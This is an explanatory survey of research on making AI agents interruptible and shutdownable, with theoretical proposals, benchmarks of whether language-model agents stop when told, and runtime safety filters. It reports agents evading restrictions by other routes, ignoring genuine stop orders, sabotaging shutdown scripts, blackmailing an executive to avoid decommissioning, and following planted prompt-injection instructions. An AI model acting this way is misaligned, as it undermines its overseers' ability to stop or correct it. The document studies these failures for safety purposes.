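An agent that learns by trial and error may come to avoid the off switch without planning to, because interruptions lower its rewards. Orseau and Armstrong (2016) showed in *Safely Interruptible Agents* that whether this happens depends on the learning rule.

Suppose a warehouse robot can take a corridor where carrying on is worth 10 and turning back is worth 2. Half the time, an operator makes it turn back. A learning rule called Sarsa estimates the corridor's value from what the robot does there, so it learns an average of 6. If a detour is worth 7, the robot will start taking the detour, where the operator can't interrupt it. Another rule, Q-learning, estimates the corridor's value from the best action available there, which is still worth 10, so the robot keeps using the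 corridor however often the operator steps in.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible in this sense and that Sarsa can be made so with a small change. The general idea, roughly as Yudkowsky (2017) puts it in *Interruptibility*, is that after an interruption the agent should update as if it had received exactly the reward it expected.

The result covers what an agent learns from interruptions that replace some of its actions. If engineers instead record a shutdown as the end of the task, with no further reward, even Q-learning will come to value the corridor less. Safe interruptibility also doesn't address an agent that already understands what a switch is and can work out what pressing it would do before anyone has pressed it.

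### Preferences between runs of the same length

Elliott Thornley's proposal is meant for agents that do understand. It starts from Thornley's own theorem, which Thorstad sets out. Under six conditions, an agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what will happen without a press, and will cause the press if it has the opposite preference.

"Preference" here describes only behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. An agent that ranks all options on a single scale lacks a preference between two of them only when they tie exactly. Utility indifference has to maintain such a tie, which the slightest improvement to either option would break.

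Preferences can be incomplete, meaning that someone can lack a preference between two options and still lack one after one of the options is improved. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, gives the example of someone who chooses at random between pistachio and mint ice cream. The same person may also choose at random between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always take mint with chips over plain mint.

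Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length, where a run lasts until shutdown. With some further conditions, this implies that an agent won't pay to change when it shuts down. Suppose leaving the button alone gives even chances of a short run worth 4 and a long run worth 10. Interfering makes the long run 90 per cent likely but costs 1 point either way:

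| | Short run | Long run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| Interfere | 3 | 9 | 8.4 |

An ordinary optimiser compares the averages and interferes. Thornley's agent compares runs of the same length, finds that interfering is worse in both columns and leaves the button alone. This works even if the points stand for something nobody wants, such as paperclips. Thornley therefore presents the idea as a third line of defence, in case training makes agents neither do what people want nor averse to resisting shutdown. This way of choosing may be easier to train than either, because a computer can measure the length of a run, while deciding what counts as manipulation takes human judgement.

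One worry is that somebody could lead an agent with incomplete preferences through a series of trades until it paid for something it could have had for free. The agent might then complete its preferences to protect itself. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid such a loss by making a plan and sticking to it.

Thorstad doubts that the original theorem describes the situation that matters. A dog may prefer eating something disgusting to leaving it, but still drop it when told to. Likewise, an urgent request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, and an agent that cares at all about people's wishes would take account of it. This argument has the same logic as the off-switch game and the same weakness, because it works only if the agent cares about the right thing and believes the warning. Thornley's proposal is for agents that don't meet those conditions.

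### Training agents to choose at random

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained agents to behave this way. An agent repeats the same task 32 times but can't see or remember its earlier choices. Each time it chooses a run of a given length, the training scheme multiplies its reward for choosing that length again by a constant factor below one. If the factor is 0.9 and the agent has chosen the long run five times and the short run never, another long run earns 59 per cent as much as an equally good short one. Because the agent can't remember what it chose, it can't alternate between lengths, so its best strategy is to choose at random.

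In the simpler experiments, agents moved around a grid collecting coins and could press a button to delay shutdown. On new grids, they scored about 0.75 out of 1 for how randomly they chose between shorter and longer runs. They collected 74 per cent of the coins available in a run of the length they chose, which was 11 to 18 per cent better than agents with an ordinary reward. The researchers hadn't expected this improvement, and suggest that random choices kept the agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

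An updated version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* adds experiments on two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The team trained them on 2,048 prompts, each offering a choice of a good short run, a bad short run, a good long run or a bad long run. Training reduced Qwen's probability of choosing a long run from 99.5 per cent to 48.7 per cent. Both models almost never picked a bad run.

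The harder test used 500 prompts of a kind the models hadn't trained on, with the same structure as the example above, where interfering raises the average score but lowers the score for every length:

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of interfering | 62 per cent | 30 per cent | 42 per cent | 23 per cent |
| Prompts on which interfering was the likeliest choice | 59 per cent | 0.6 per cent | 53 per cent | 0 per cent |

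The models had learned something more general than the training task. But an agent with a 30 per cent chance of interfering at each of ten independent opportunities would have a 97 per cent chance of interfering at least once. Llama also generalised too far, becoming reluctant to affect its shutdown time even when doing so improved the score for every length. These were small models choosing from lists of options, so the results provide little evidence about a capable agent that has to find its own ways to interfere.

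Thorstad's main objection is that choosing run lengths at random makes an agent less useful. If a short run yields 1 coin and a long run 100, an agent that picks a length at random collects 50.5 coins on average, while an ordinary agent collects 100. The experiments' measure of usefulness does not count this loss, because it compares each run only with others of the same length. Cullen and colleagues know this. Thornley argues that agents that merely refuse to accept a loss in order to change their shutdown time can still be useful in the ordinary sense, but nobody has yet tested that claim.

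The design also doesn't rule out an agent building others that lack its neutrality. In the discussion of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, a defender of the proposal concedes this but points out that exact copies would be neutral too, and that the agent wouldn't give anything up to hide what it was building.

### Putting obedience first

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks the agent's objectives instead. The agent has separate scores for deferring to a person, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible side effects and doing its task. It maximises their weighted sum, with the weights set so that the task score can never outweigh the safety scores.

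Suppose the task score runs from −1 to 1, and the smallest side effect that counts lowers the side-effect score by 0.1. Weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 then meet Nayebi's conditions. Waiting for permission scores 1 for deference and acting without it scores −1, a difference of 68 once multiplied by the deference weight of 34. The most the agent could gain from truthfulness, side effects and the task together is 44 + 21 + 2 = 67, so it waits.

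Nayebi's agent defers no matter how confident it is or how unreliable the person is. In the earlier example, deferring to a person whose answers are no better than a coin toss gives −1 and switching off gives 0, but the agent still defers. It would also defer to the toddler in the car. Unlike in the off-switch game, deference doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs, but the outcome depends more on the person.

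In practice, developers would have to train models to estimate the five scores. Nayebi proves that for a single decision, the chance of a violation is at most a constant times the error. With the weights above, the constant is about 11. Even with perfect planning, keeping the chance below 1 in 10,000 would require the estimated total to be within about two millionths of the true total, which can vary by more than 150. The theorem also requires this accuracy in every possible case, so a scorer that was perfect except for one answer in 10,000 wouldn't qualify.

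The theorem for many rounds is much more restrictive. Let γ be the value the agent gives to a reward one round away, relative to an immediate one. The theorem holds only if a safety margin, which is always smaller than the fourth weight, exceeds 2γ/(1 − γ) times a total that is always more than four times that weight. This is possible only if γ is below 1/9, so the agent must care very little about the future. The bound on violations then grows more than ninefold with each extra round. The design may behave far better than its bound, but the proof gives little assurance about an agent that works for hours.

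Nayebi also shows that no program can decide whether an arbitrary hacked agent will ever break the rules, a limit like the one Alfonseca and colleagues found for a harm checker.

The designs can be combined. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for using the three ingredients in its title together. Non-Archimedean utilities rank goals so strictly that no amount of a lower one makes up for a loss in a higher one, so designers would not have to choose how much weight to give each goal.

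### Who gives the orders

An agent that always accepts correction is only as good as the people correcting it. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit to people are logically independent, so an agent can obey perfectly and do harm on balance, or ignore its off switch and do good on balance. Making the agent more willing to refuse is also risky, because a model that resists bad instructions may also resist correction. *The Pushback Paradox* (2026) makes this point in a study of how far a single user instruction can move twelve language models from the action they would otherwise choose.

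One reply is to add conditions on the person. In *Human Control* (2023), Carey and Everitt proved that an obedient agent does no harm on average if shutting it down at the start is harmless and the person always stops it when stopping has the better expected outcome. Nayebi's proof of benefit relies on this result. The theorem is useful, but its conditions exclude bad or careless overseers.

An agent that accepts every order to stop need not accept every order to act. Thornley's proposal covers only shutdown, whereas full corrigibility also lets the programmers change the agent's goals, which gives a malicious owner many more ways to misuse it. A system that always stops but sometimes refuses to start gives that owner less power. Stopping can still do harm, as when a car stops in the path of an ambulance, and an owner who can retrain the system can remove its refusals.

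Designers can also restrict who may give orders. Holtman's safety layer accepts changes only from "authorized parties", but an authorised order can still be a bad one. Sharing the authority helps more. In the original example, a corrupt overseer who allows everything lowers the average to −2. If an action needs approval from two people, one corrupt and the other honest but wrong 10 per cent of the time, the average is 4.6, the same as with the honest overseer alone. With two honest overseers who err independently, it is about 4.8. This arrangement fails if both take instructions from the same corrupt employer, so somebody outside the company also needs the power to stop the system.

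## Do language-model agents yield when told to stop?

Authority to stop a system is of little use if the system keeps running after being told to stop. Many companies now build agents by connecting a language model to tools such as a web browser or a command line. The model receives instructions, generates an action, receives the result and generates the next action. An operator who controls the machine can always kill the process, but people often just send the agent a message. The model receives that message as more text, alongside the task and everything the agent has read and done so far.

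Agents already do things that warrant stopping them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluator METR, examined a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents coordinated over several days a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Tasks that no agent should finish

Li and colleagues call an AI system controllable if people can reliably control it while it runs and it stays useful when nobody steps in. They argue that training a model to behave well doesn't guarantee this. A model that usually makes safe choices may still ignore an order when it makes a bad choice.

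ControlBench is a benchmark of 900 tasks, 150 in each of six categories: keeping unauthorised access to a system, tampering with software that others rely on, running commands without permission, extracting hidden instructions, evading rules or monitoring, and gathering information about internal systems. Each task combines a goal with a restriction, such as a stop condition or a limit on permissions, and specifies what the agent must not do. Language models wrote and filtered a large pool of candidate tasks. Human annotators then removed duplicates and unrealistic tasks, and revised unclear ones.

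The agent was GPT-5.2 running in OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, inside sealed containers stocked with fake credentials. The team tested it with no added safeguards, with a set of public safety rules called SafeSkills, and with AutoSkills, which selects relevant rules for each session and writes new ones after sessions that went wrong or nearly did. A second language model read the full log of each session and decided whether the agent's behaviour was harmful. These are the proportions of sessions that it judged harmful:

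| Set-up | All tasks | Gathering internal information | Keeping unauthorised access |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added safeguards | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| SafeSkills | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| AutoSkills | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.72 |

The agents often acknowledged a restriction, added a few words of caution, then pursued the forbidden goal by another route. Li and colleagues conclude that agents treat control signals as preferences in a conversation, when these signals should be binding.

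The safeguards did little, with SafeSkills preventing about 45 failures in 900 tasks and AutoSkills about 36. If we treat the runs as independent, chance alone could shift each difference by about 40 tasks in either direction. The set-ups also differed, with the unprotected agent getting 15 minutes per session and up to eight retries, and the others ten minutes and five retries. Both safeguards consisted largely of written rules added to the agent's instructions, and *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis of interruptibility, argues that an instruction, however firm, is only one more input to the model's decision. Li and colleagues want a separate layer of software between the agent and its tools that can block actions whatever the model decides.

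Their rates are good evidence that written rules didn't make this agent safe. They are much weaker evidence about whether it would stop when told to. Li and colleagues call the score a failure-to-yield rate, but the judge decided whether a session was harmful, which is a different question. In some tasks, the restriction was only implicit. Three very different agents could all score 0.63:

- One refuses 37 per cent of the tasks at the outset and finishes the others whatever anybody says.
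- Another starts every task, but notices the restriction in 37 per cent of them and stops before doing any harm.
- A third refuses 37 per cent of the tasks and would drop any of the others the moment an operator told it to, but no operator does.

Only the third is safe to run under supervision. To identify it, a tester would have to run each task with and without a stop order and compare the results. The score also leaves out half of the definition. Every task is dangerous, so an agent that refused all work would get a perfect score of zero despite being useless.

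The results cover one model, which OpenAI has since replaced. Newer models may refuse more of these tasks, which would lower the score even if they were no better at stopping.

### Interrupting ordinary work

A stop order is easier to study when the task is harmless, because the agent then has no other reason to stop. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) took recordings of agents doing ordinary programming work, cut each one off at a random point and inserted a request to stop. They then gave the unfinished recording to a model and watched what it did next. They used six versions of the request, from a plain "stop now" to a notice that the agent had used 95 per cent of its budget.

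An agent has good reason to doubt a request to stop, because anyone who can put text into a file or web page can write "stop immediately" in it. The team therefore gave the models a tool to check whether a request carried the trusted operator's signature. A model could stop, postpone stopping, refuse, or check the signature first.

The study tested seven models on 50 tasks from each of three sources. Two were standard programming benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and the third was SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions. Each of six stop requests was tried at ten positions in every task, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models failed to stop in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 failed in at most 0.3 per cent of tests on each source. Qwen 3.8 27B, a smaller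 model with downloadable weights, failed in 11.7 per cent of tests on Terminal-Bench.

These rates are far below ControlBench's, mostly because the two tests measure different things. An agent that obeys instructions to stop may still do harm when it receives none.

The rates rose when the team took the signature check away. They also ran a separate test in which they hid a stop request in data that the agent read during its task, where the right response was to ignore it. These are the results on Terminal-Bench:

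| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no signature check | Stopped for a planted request, no signature check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7 per cent | 47.5 per cent | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5 per cent | 6.7 per cent | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9 per cent | 29.1 per cent | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1 per cent | 4.0 per cent | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4 per cent | 7.3 per cent | 15 of 32 |
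| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3 per cent | 3.7 per cent | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0 per cent | 23.0 per cent | 1 of 32 |

Without the check, the models that obeyed genuine requests most readily also tended to obey planted ones. Fable 5 ignored nearly all the planted requests, but also almost a quarter of the genuine ones. Which error is worse depends on the job. A coding agent that obeys a forged stop request loses an afternoon's work, whereas an attacker who could halt an agent guarding a network could then break in easily. A signature lets the agent tell genuine requests from planted ones, so much of what looks like disobedience in the third column may be reasonable doubt about whether the request was genuine.

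On SWE-chat, 61 per cent of the failures to stop came after the model had checked the signature and learned that the request was genuine. Models often said that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. When a budget warning ordered Kimi K3 to stop, it took the warning as a reason to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". But in 18.5 per cent of the SWE-chat failures, the model agreed to stop and then chose "postpone", which looks more like choosing the wrong option by mistake than resisting.

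In most failures on the two programming benchmarks, the model simply issued its next command, so an operator who watched only for refusals would miss them. However, each of these tests allowed only one reply, or two if the model checked the signature, so a model that would have run one more command and then stopped counts as a failure.

The averages also hide conditions in which models failed more often. On SWE-chat, Qwen failed to stop in 18.2 per cent of the tests with the plainest request. On Terminal-Bench, its failure rate fell from 21.6 per cent near the start of a recording to 2.9 per cent near the end, mainly because it treated later requests as suspicious less often. On SWE-bench, the rate for all models together rose from 0.3 per cent near the start to 1.2 per cent near the end, as more of them responded that they were almost done.

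A model might behave better if it recognises a test. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The benchmark transcripts averaged at least 0.95. The SWE-chat transcripts averaged 0.79, close to the 0.81 that the same judges gave to transcripts from real use. This makes the low failure rates on SWE-chat more believable than those on the benchmarks, although the judges were not the models under test.

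### Before the order arrives

An agent could also prevent a stop order from taking effect or from being sent. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent would pass their test perfectly if it talked its operator out of ever requesting a shutdown. The models they tested also couldn't tamper with anything, because the team blocked the models' commands.

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested whether agents would allow themselves to be shut down. As Thorstad describes the experiment, models worked through a series of questions and learned partway that requesting the next question would run a script that shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later questions. Across more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, according to *The Law of Stop*, some models sabotaged the shutdown in up to 97 per cent of runs, even when explicitly instructed to allow it. Thorstad doubts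 that this shows a general tendency to resist shutdown, and suggests that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models may count as evidence against such a tendency.

Both readings can be right. Even if resistance is uncommon, it matters to anyone who deploys a model that resists. The experiment also suggests the simple precaution of putting the shutdown script where the agent can't edit it.

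An agent could also put pressure on the person who decides whether to stop it. *The Law of Stop* cites an Anthropic study in which leading models, told in a simulated company that they were about to be decommissioned, blackmailed the executive responsible in 79 to 96 per cent of runs. The scenario was artificial, so those rates are weak evidence of how often this would happen in a real office. The results do show that a model can have a good record of obeying stop requests and still try to avoid receiving one, because a test of obedience puts it in a very different position from this one.

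### Changing course

Operators often want to redirect an agent rather than stop it. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of redirection on 165 web tasks, such as finding a product or editing a project page. About 60 per cent of the way through each task, a simulated user added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a condition.

Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the six models, completed 55 per cent of the tasks after a requirement was added. The other five completed 23 to 44 per cent. Most successes came within about ten actions of the change. On tasks where the user corrected a mistake, agents that were not given the correction almost always failed, which confirms that the others had used it.

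These models are about a year old, and newer ones probably do better. The scores also don't distinguish agents that fail to accept a correction from agents that accept it but still get the task wrong, though the result is the same for the operator. An agent that is easy to stop may still be hard to redirect, because stopping takes one action, while switching to a new task takes all the skill that task requires.

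### Estimating what a model can reach

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) uses the reachable sets of control theory to study how far messages can steer a model. It treats a conversation as a control system in which the state is the text so far, the input is the user's next message and the output is some measured property of the reply, such as its length or formality. The analysis needs only the range of outputs that the user's messages can bring about, whereas Kalman's state controllability would require that a user could produce any text.

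Nobody can calculate this range from a model's billions of parameters, but anyone can estimate it by sampling. Choose inputs at random from some fixed source and divide the possible outputs into regions. Suppose that one region receives at least a fraction p of the outputs. A single sample misses it with probability at most 1 − p, so m independent samples all miss it with probability at most

(1 − p)ᵐ

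With p = 0.05 and m = 59, this is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.0485. So 59 samples are enough to hit any given region that holds at least 5 per cent of the probability, with 95 per cent confidence. (With 58 samples, the chance of a miss is still 5.1 per cent.)

The chance of missing at least one of N regions is no more than the sum of their individual chances of being missed, which is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. For ten regions, 104 samples bring this bound below 5 per cent. The argument doesn't depend on how the model works, so it holds for any model. When Cheng and colleagues checked it on a real model, about 40 samples were enough.

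That gives the reachable set for one opening of a conversation. A user needs to be able to steer the model however the conversation began, so Cheng and colleagues repeat the procedure for many openings. They estimate the controllable set as the outputs reached from every opening. If 29 openings are tried, an output that can be reached from fewer than 90 per cent of openings has less than a 5 per cent chance of being reached from all 29. The full method uses more openings, and more samples for each, because errors can arise both in estimating each reachable set and in combining them.

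### Half the range of formality

In the main experiment, a simulated user asked for a story with a level of formality chosen at random between 0 and 1. A scoring model rated the reply's formality. The user then told the tested model whether its reply was too formal or too informal, gave both the requested and the measured level, and asked again, for up to five turns.

None of the three small models tested could cover the full range this way. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) reports that Gemma3-4B's controllable set covered "barely half the output range" after five turns. When the first message also contained five sample sentences at different levels, Gemma3-4B and Qwen3-4B reached the whole range, but SmolLM3-3B still didn't.

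Models often overshot their targets even though each message told them how far off they were. In one conversation, the user asked Qwen3-4B for a formality of 96 per cent. The first reply scored 99.7, and after three corrections the score was still 99.6.

Among Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the controllable share of the range grew with model size. But a model that can reach a level may not produce it on request. Even the largest of these models missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for levels picked at random. By contrast, SmolLM3-3B nearly always gave the right kind of number when asked for an odd or even one, but it failed the controllability test for that task because its success depended on how the conversation had begun.

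The sampling bound shows only that the chosen inputs seldom lead Gemma3-4B to the uncovered half of its range. Amo Alonso and Pavone go too far when they describe that half as provably unreachable and write that no admissible sequence of interventions could push the model there. Cheng and colleagues confirmed by hand that some input does produce the extremes of formality, and five examples were enough to make the whole range reachable, so the limit found in the experiment applies to one way of prompting the model.

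The same confusion affects a larger claim by Amo Alonso and Pavone, who recommend such estimates to regulators because, unlike a benchmark score, a certificate of this kind holds for any distribution of prompts. Cheng and colleagues say plainly that their guarantees don't carry over to a new source of inputs. The method assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, but it applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled, and an attacker would choose inputs from a different one.

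Rare outputs are a problem even without an attacker. Finding a kind of output that a model produces one time in a thousand takes about 3,000 samples, and finding one that it produces one time in a million takes about 3 million. Sampling is therefore a good way to learn whether users can get what they commonly want from a model, but it provides poor evidence that the model will never do something disastrous.

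Reachability is not enough for a stop order, which has to work every time, because an output counts as reachable if only some inputs produce it. The same arithmetic applies to both, however. If an agent obeys 59 independent stop orders in a row, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that it ignores fewer than 5 per cent of such orders. Showing with the same confidence that it ignores fewer than 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 orders without a failure. Four of the models in *ShutdownMod*, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, stopped in all 3,000 of their SWE-chat tests. If those tests were independent, a tester could be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate was below 0.1 per cent. But the tests reused 50 sessions and six wordings, so they support a weaker conclusion.

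Amo Alonso and Pavone regard control through messages as the last line of defence, because the model has already chosen its action by the time anyone can respond. They would also intervene earlier, inside the model. One method they describe estimates a property such as negativity from the model's internal activations. If the estimate falls outside a set range, the method makes the smallest change that brings it back, and otherwise it changes nothing. On one language model, this reduced negative text while keeping the writing natural. Using it to make agents stop would require an equally good internal measure of whether an agent is about to ignore an order, which is much harder to label than the mood of a sentence.

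## A certified ceiling on harm from agents that use tools

In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Baheri and Wei (2026) built the kind of filter between an agent and its tools that Li and colleagues called for. They also developed a way to calculate a ceiling on the chance that an agent does irreversible harm during a task with the filter in place. They treat the language model as the controller, and the files, databases and mail servers it acts on as the system to be controlled. Companies replace their models every few months, so the ceiling has to hold without assumptions about the model.

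### Facts and permitted actions

An agent's full state is its transcript, which can grow without limit. Baheri and Wei replace it with a short list of yes-or-no facts that an engineer chooses for the job. For an agent that tidies a company's files, these might be whether it is in a protected folder, whether someone has confirmed the change, and whether it has already permanently destroyed something. Three facts give at most eight states. The possible actions are a fixed set of tool-call types, such as read, write, delete and send, plus HALT, which ends the task and hands control to a person.

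The filter is a table of the actions permitted in each state, which always include HALT. If the agent proposes any other action, the filter can end the task, or refuse and ask again.

The calculation assumes that, given the current facts and the action, nothing else in the transcript affects what happens next. It also assumes that harm is permanent, that halting is always possible and safe, and that the software responds to an action in the same way whoever takes it. The engineer must also list every state that each action could lead to, but doesn't need to know how likely each one is.

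### What a clean record is worth

Suppose the logs contain 300 uses of an archiving tool, none of which destroyed anything. By the same arithmetic as for stop orders, an engineer can be 95 per cent confident that the tool's failure rate is below about 1 per cent, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 4.9 per cent. A task with ten such steps could still go wrong with a probability of up to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 per cent. If the budget for the whole task is 5 per cent, each step can have about 0.5 per cent, and showing that takes about 600 clean uses. (Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, also divides a risk budget equally among the steps.)

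The 95 per cent confidence applies to one action. If the ten steps use ten different actions, ten separate limits must all be right, and the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 50 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident in all ten, the engineer needs 99.5 per cent confidence in each, which takes about 1,060 clean uses per action.

Baheri and Wei share out their confidence in this way over every uncertain combination of state and action. Their formula also has to cover actions that sometimes fail. For an action with two possible outcomes, it adds this margin to the failure rate in the logs:

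√(ln(2R/δ) / 2n)

Here n is the number of logged uses, R the number of combinations and δ the accepted chance that any of the limits is wrong. With 300 clean uses, one combination and δ = 0.05, the margin is 7.8 per cent, compared with 1 per cent from the simpler calculation. The margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so reaching 0.5 per cent takes about 74,000 uses. The closest earlier work, *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), uses limits that are tighter for actions that have never failed, but its data come from a simulator, which can repeat an action any number of times.

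Ordinary logs are harder to use because past results influence what an agent does next. For example, an agent might give up on a tool after the first failure. Baheri and Wei therefore fix n before looking at the logs and count only the first n uses. If the logs contain fewer than n, they assume the action could lead to any outcome on the engineer's list, including the worst.

### Why the choice of agent doesn't matter

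The program combines the limits on single actions into a ceiling for the whole task by working backwards. With no steps left, the risk is 1 if the agent has already done harm and 0 otherwise. With k steps left, the program averages the risks of the states that each permitted action could lead to, using the least favourable probabilities consistent with the logs. It takes the highest of these averages as the risk.

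Suppose archiving has a risk of at most 1 per cent per use and renaming at most 0.2 per cent. The ceiling over ten steps is 9.6 per cent, calculated as if the agent archived every time. An agent that alternates between the two has a risk of at most 5.8 per cent. An agent can base its choices on everything it has read, toss a coin or try to do damage, but it must still pick a permitted action at each step, and no mixture of actions is riskier than the riskiest one. The outcome of each action then depends on the software. The ceiling therefore holds for every controller behind the filter, including models that nobody has built yet, much as the invariant set on the F-16 protected the plane whatever the pilot did.

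To design the filter, the program starts by permitting everything and then forbids one action at a time until the ceiling is within the budget. It prioritizes bans that remove a lot of risk, barely hinder a competent agent and leave a route to the goal. The search always succeeds, because a filter that permits only HALT has no risk, but the resulting filter may be useless.

### Testing the ceiling

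Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a grid of 49 squares where they knew the true probabilities. The agent had to get from one corner to the opposite one while avoiding a block of nine squares in the middle, and 16 per cent of its moves slipped. Without a filter, the worst possible controller was almost certain to enter the block within 16 moves. With a budget of 10 per cent and 12,000 logged episodes, the program built a filter with a certified ceiling of 7.2 per cent. The true worst-case risk was 0.9 per cent. They then built filters from 100 fresh sets of logs at each of two sizes, and the true risk never exceeded the ceiling.

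When the ceiling is eight times the true risk, much of the budget goes unused. The filter forbade 50.5 per cent of the available state-action combinations, and would have forbidden only 25.5 per cent if it could have used the discarded logs. With ten times as many episodes, the ceiling for the same filter fell to 2.3 per cent.

The second test was a simulated file system. The agent had to get confirmation and then make a change in a production folder. It could do harm by gaining write access before confirmation and then writing or deleting, or by deleting files elsewhere and then using the send tool. The logs came from 4,000 episodes of a scripted agent that never did either. Baheri and Wei built five filters from them:

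| Filter | Certified risk | Risk with a hostile controller | Combinations forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids anything seen fewer than ten times | None given | 0 | 80.2 per cent |
| Bayesian, starting from assumed probabilities | 0 | 0 | 8.3 per cent |
| Treats the estimated probabilities as exact | 0 | 100 per cent | 0 |
| Certifies only the agent that made the logs | 0 | 100 per cent | 0 |
| Baheri and Wei's | 0 | 0 | 4.2 per cent |

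A competent agent succeeded in 99 per cent of episodes with any of the filters in place. The third filter failed because it treated dangers absent from the logs as impossible.

Baheri and Wei's certified risk of zero seems to have come from the filter, which blocked every route to harm on the engineers' list of possible outcomes. It can hardly have come from counting, because by their own formula 4,000 clean uses still leave a margin of at least 2 per cent for an action that might do harm directly. That is a good use of the list, but it means that this test mostly shows the list's value and provides little evidence about the statistics.

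They then put language models behind the same filter without rebuilding it. The models were versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each at two settings of randomness. Each controller ran 150 episodes. In 39 of these, the first file the agent read contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. These are the results for the scripted agent and for the models at the less random setting:

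| Controller | Unsafe without filter | Unsafe with filter | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0 | 0 | 99.3 per cent | 99.3 per cent |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70.7 per cent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78.7 per cent | 0 | 3.3 per cent | 38.7 per cent |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.7 per cent | 0 | 55.3 per cent | 55.3 per cent |

Without the filter, the 7B model carried out the hidden instruction in 31 of the 39 attacked episodes. Adding the filter did not lower its success rate. The 3B model did much better with the filter because it tended to take write access too early and, when refused, went back for the confirmation it had skipped. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) likewise found that blocking bad tool calls can raise success by preventing damage that would have made a task impossible to finish. The 1.5B model always opened with a forbidden call and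 never completed the task.

These models are small and about two years old. If the assumptions hold, a stronger model can't exceed the ceiling either, so a more informative test would have a strong model search for ways to break the assumptions.

### What filters cost elsewhere

Ray put small language models between an agent and its tools to judge each call. The strictest judge cut successful attacks from 45 in 949 episodes to 4, but it blocked 78 per cent of calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4 to 18.0 per cent. A more lenient judge blocked 12 per cent of calls and hardly affected the agent's work, but 30 attacks still succeeded.

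Ray also proved that you can't determine how much blocking an agent will need from logs recorded without a filter. Even if two agents' unfiltered logs look the same, one may stop after a refusal while the other proposes something else harmful. Baheri and Wei's ceiling still holds because it covers every possible reaction to a refusal. But a company has to run its agent with the filter on to find out how useful the agent will be.

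A rival method, *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), learns from logs how the agent itself behaves. It predicts the chance that the agent will stay safe and intervenes when that chance falls below a threshold. In simulated household tasks, adding a warning to the agent's prompt reduced unsafe behaviour by 65 per cent and preserved 80 per cent of task completions. Halting the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by up to 94 per cent, but the agent finished fewer tasks. Because the predictions are based on one agent's behaviour, an agent with a new model needs new logs. The method can in principle come with a statistical guarantee, but the predictive models for its driving tests used only 30 recordings per scenario, far fewer than a guarantee requires.

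### Steering clear instead of stopping

All of Baheri and Wei's results assume that halting is safe, which is reasonable for a file-tidying agent but not for a moving car. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) trained a filter called ReGuard that replaces an unsafe action with a better one. ReGuard is a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, trained by trial and error in simulators. For each action, it estimates how close the agent would come to failure even if it acted as safely as possible afterwards. If the estimate shows that the action would make failure unavoidable, ReGuard substitutes another, so it serves as both the monitor and the backup controller.

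In the driving test, the model read a description of the car's position and steered left, right or straight ahead to get past two obstacles at constant speed. ReGuard, steering by itself, reached the goal in 77.3 per cent of runs and failed in 18.8 per cent. A filter with direct access to the simulator's state reached the goal in 85.2 per cent and failed in 13.2 per cent. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning and no training on the task, reached the goal in 39.5 per cent.

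In a shopping test, the agent could remove up to five items to bring a cart under $50. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o, while the untrained Llama-3.2-1B succeeded with five. In the last test ReGuard advised a simulated driver, played by another language model, whenever it judged the driver's intended action dangerous. Failures fell from 54.7 to 25.4 per cent. With a driver who ignored any advice that didn't sound urgent, they fell from 67.8 to 57.1 per cent. (The researchers told ReGuard the correct action, so this part tested how well it could persuade.)

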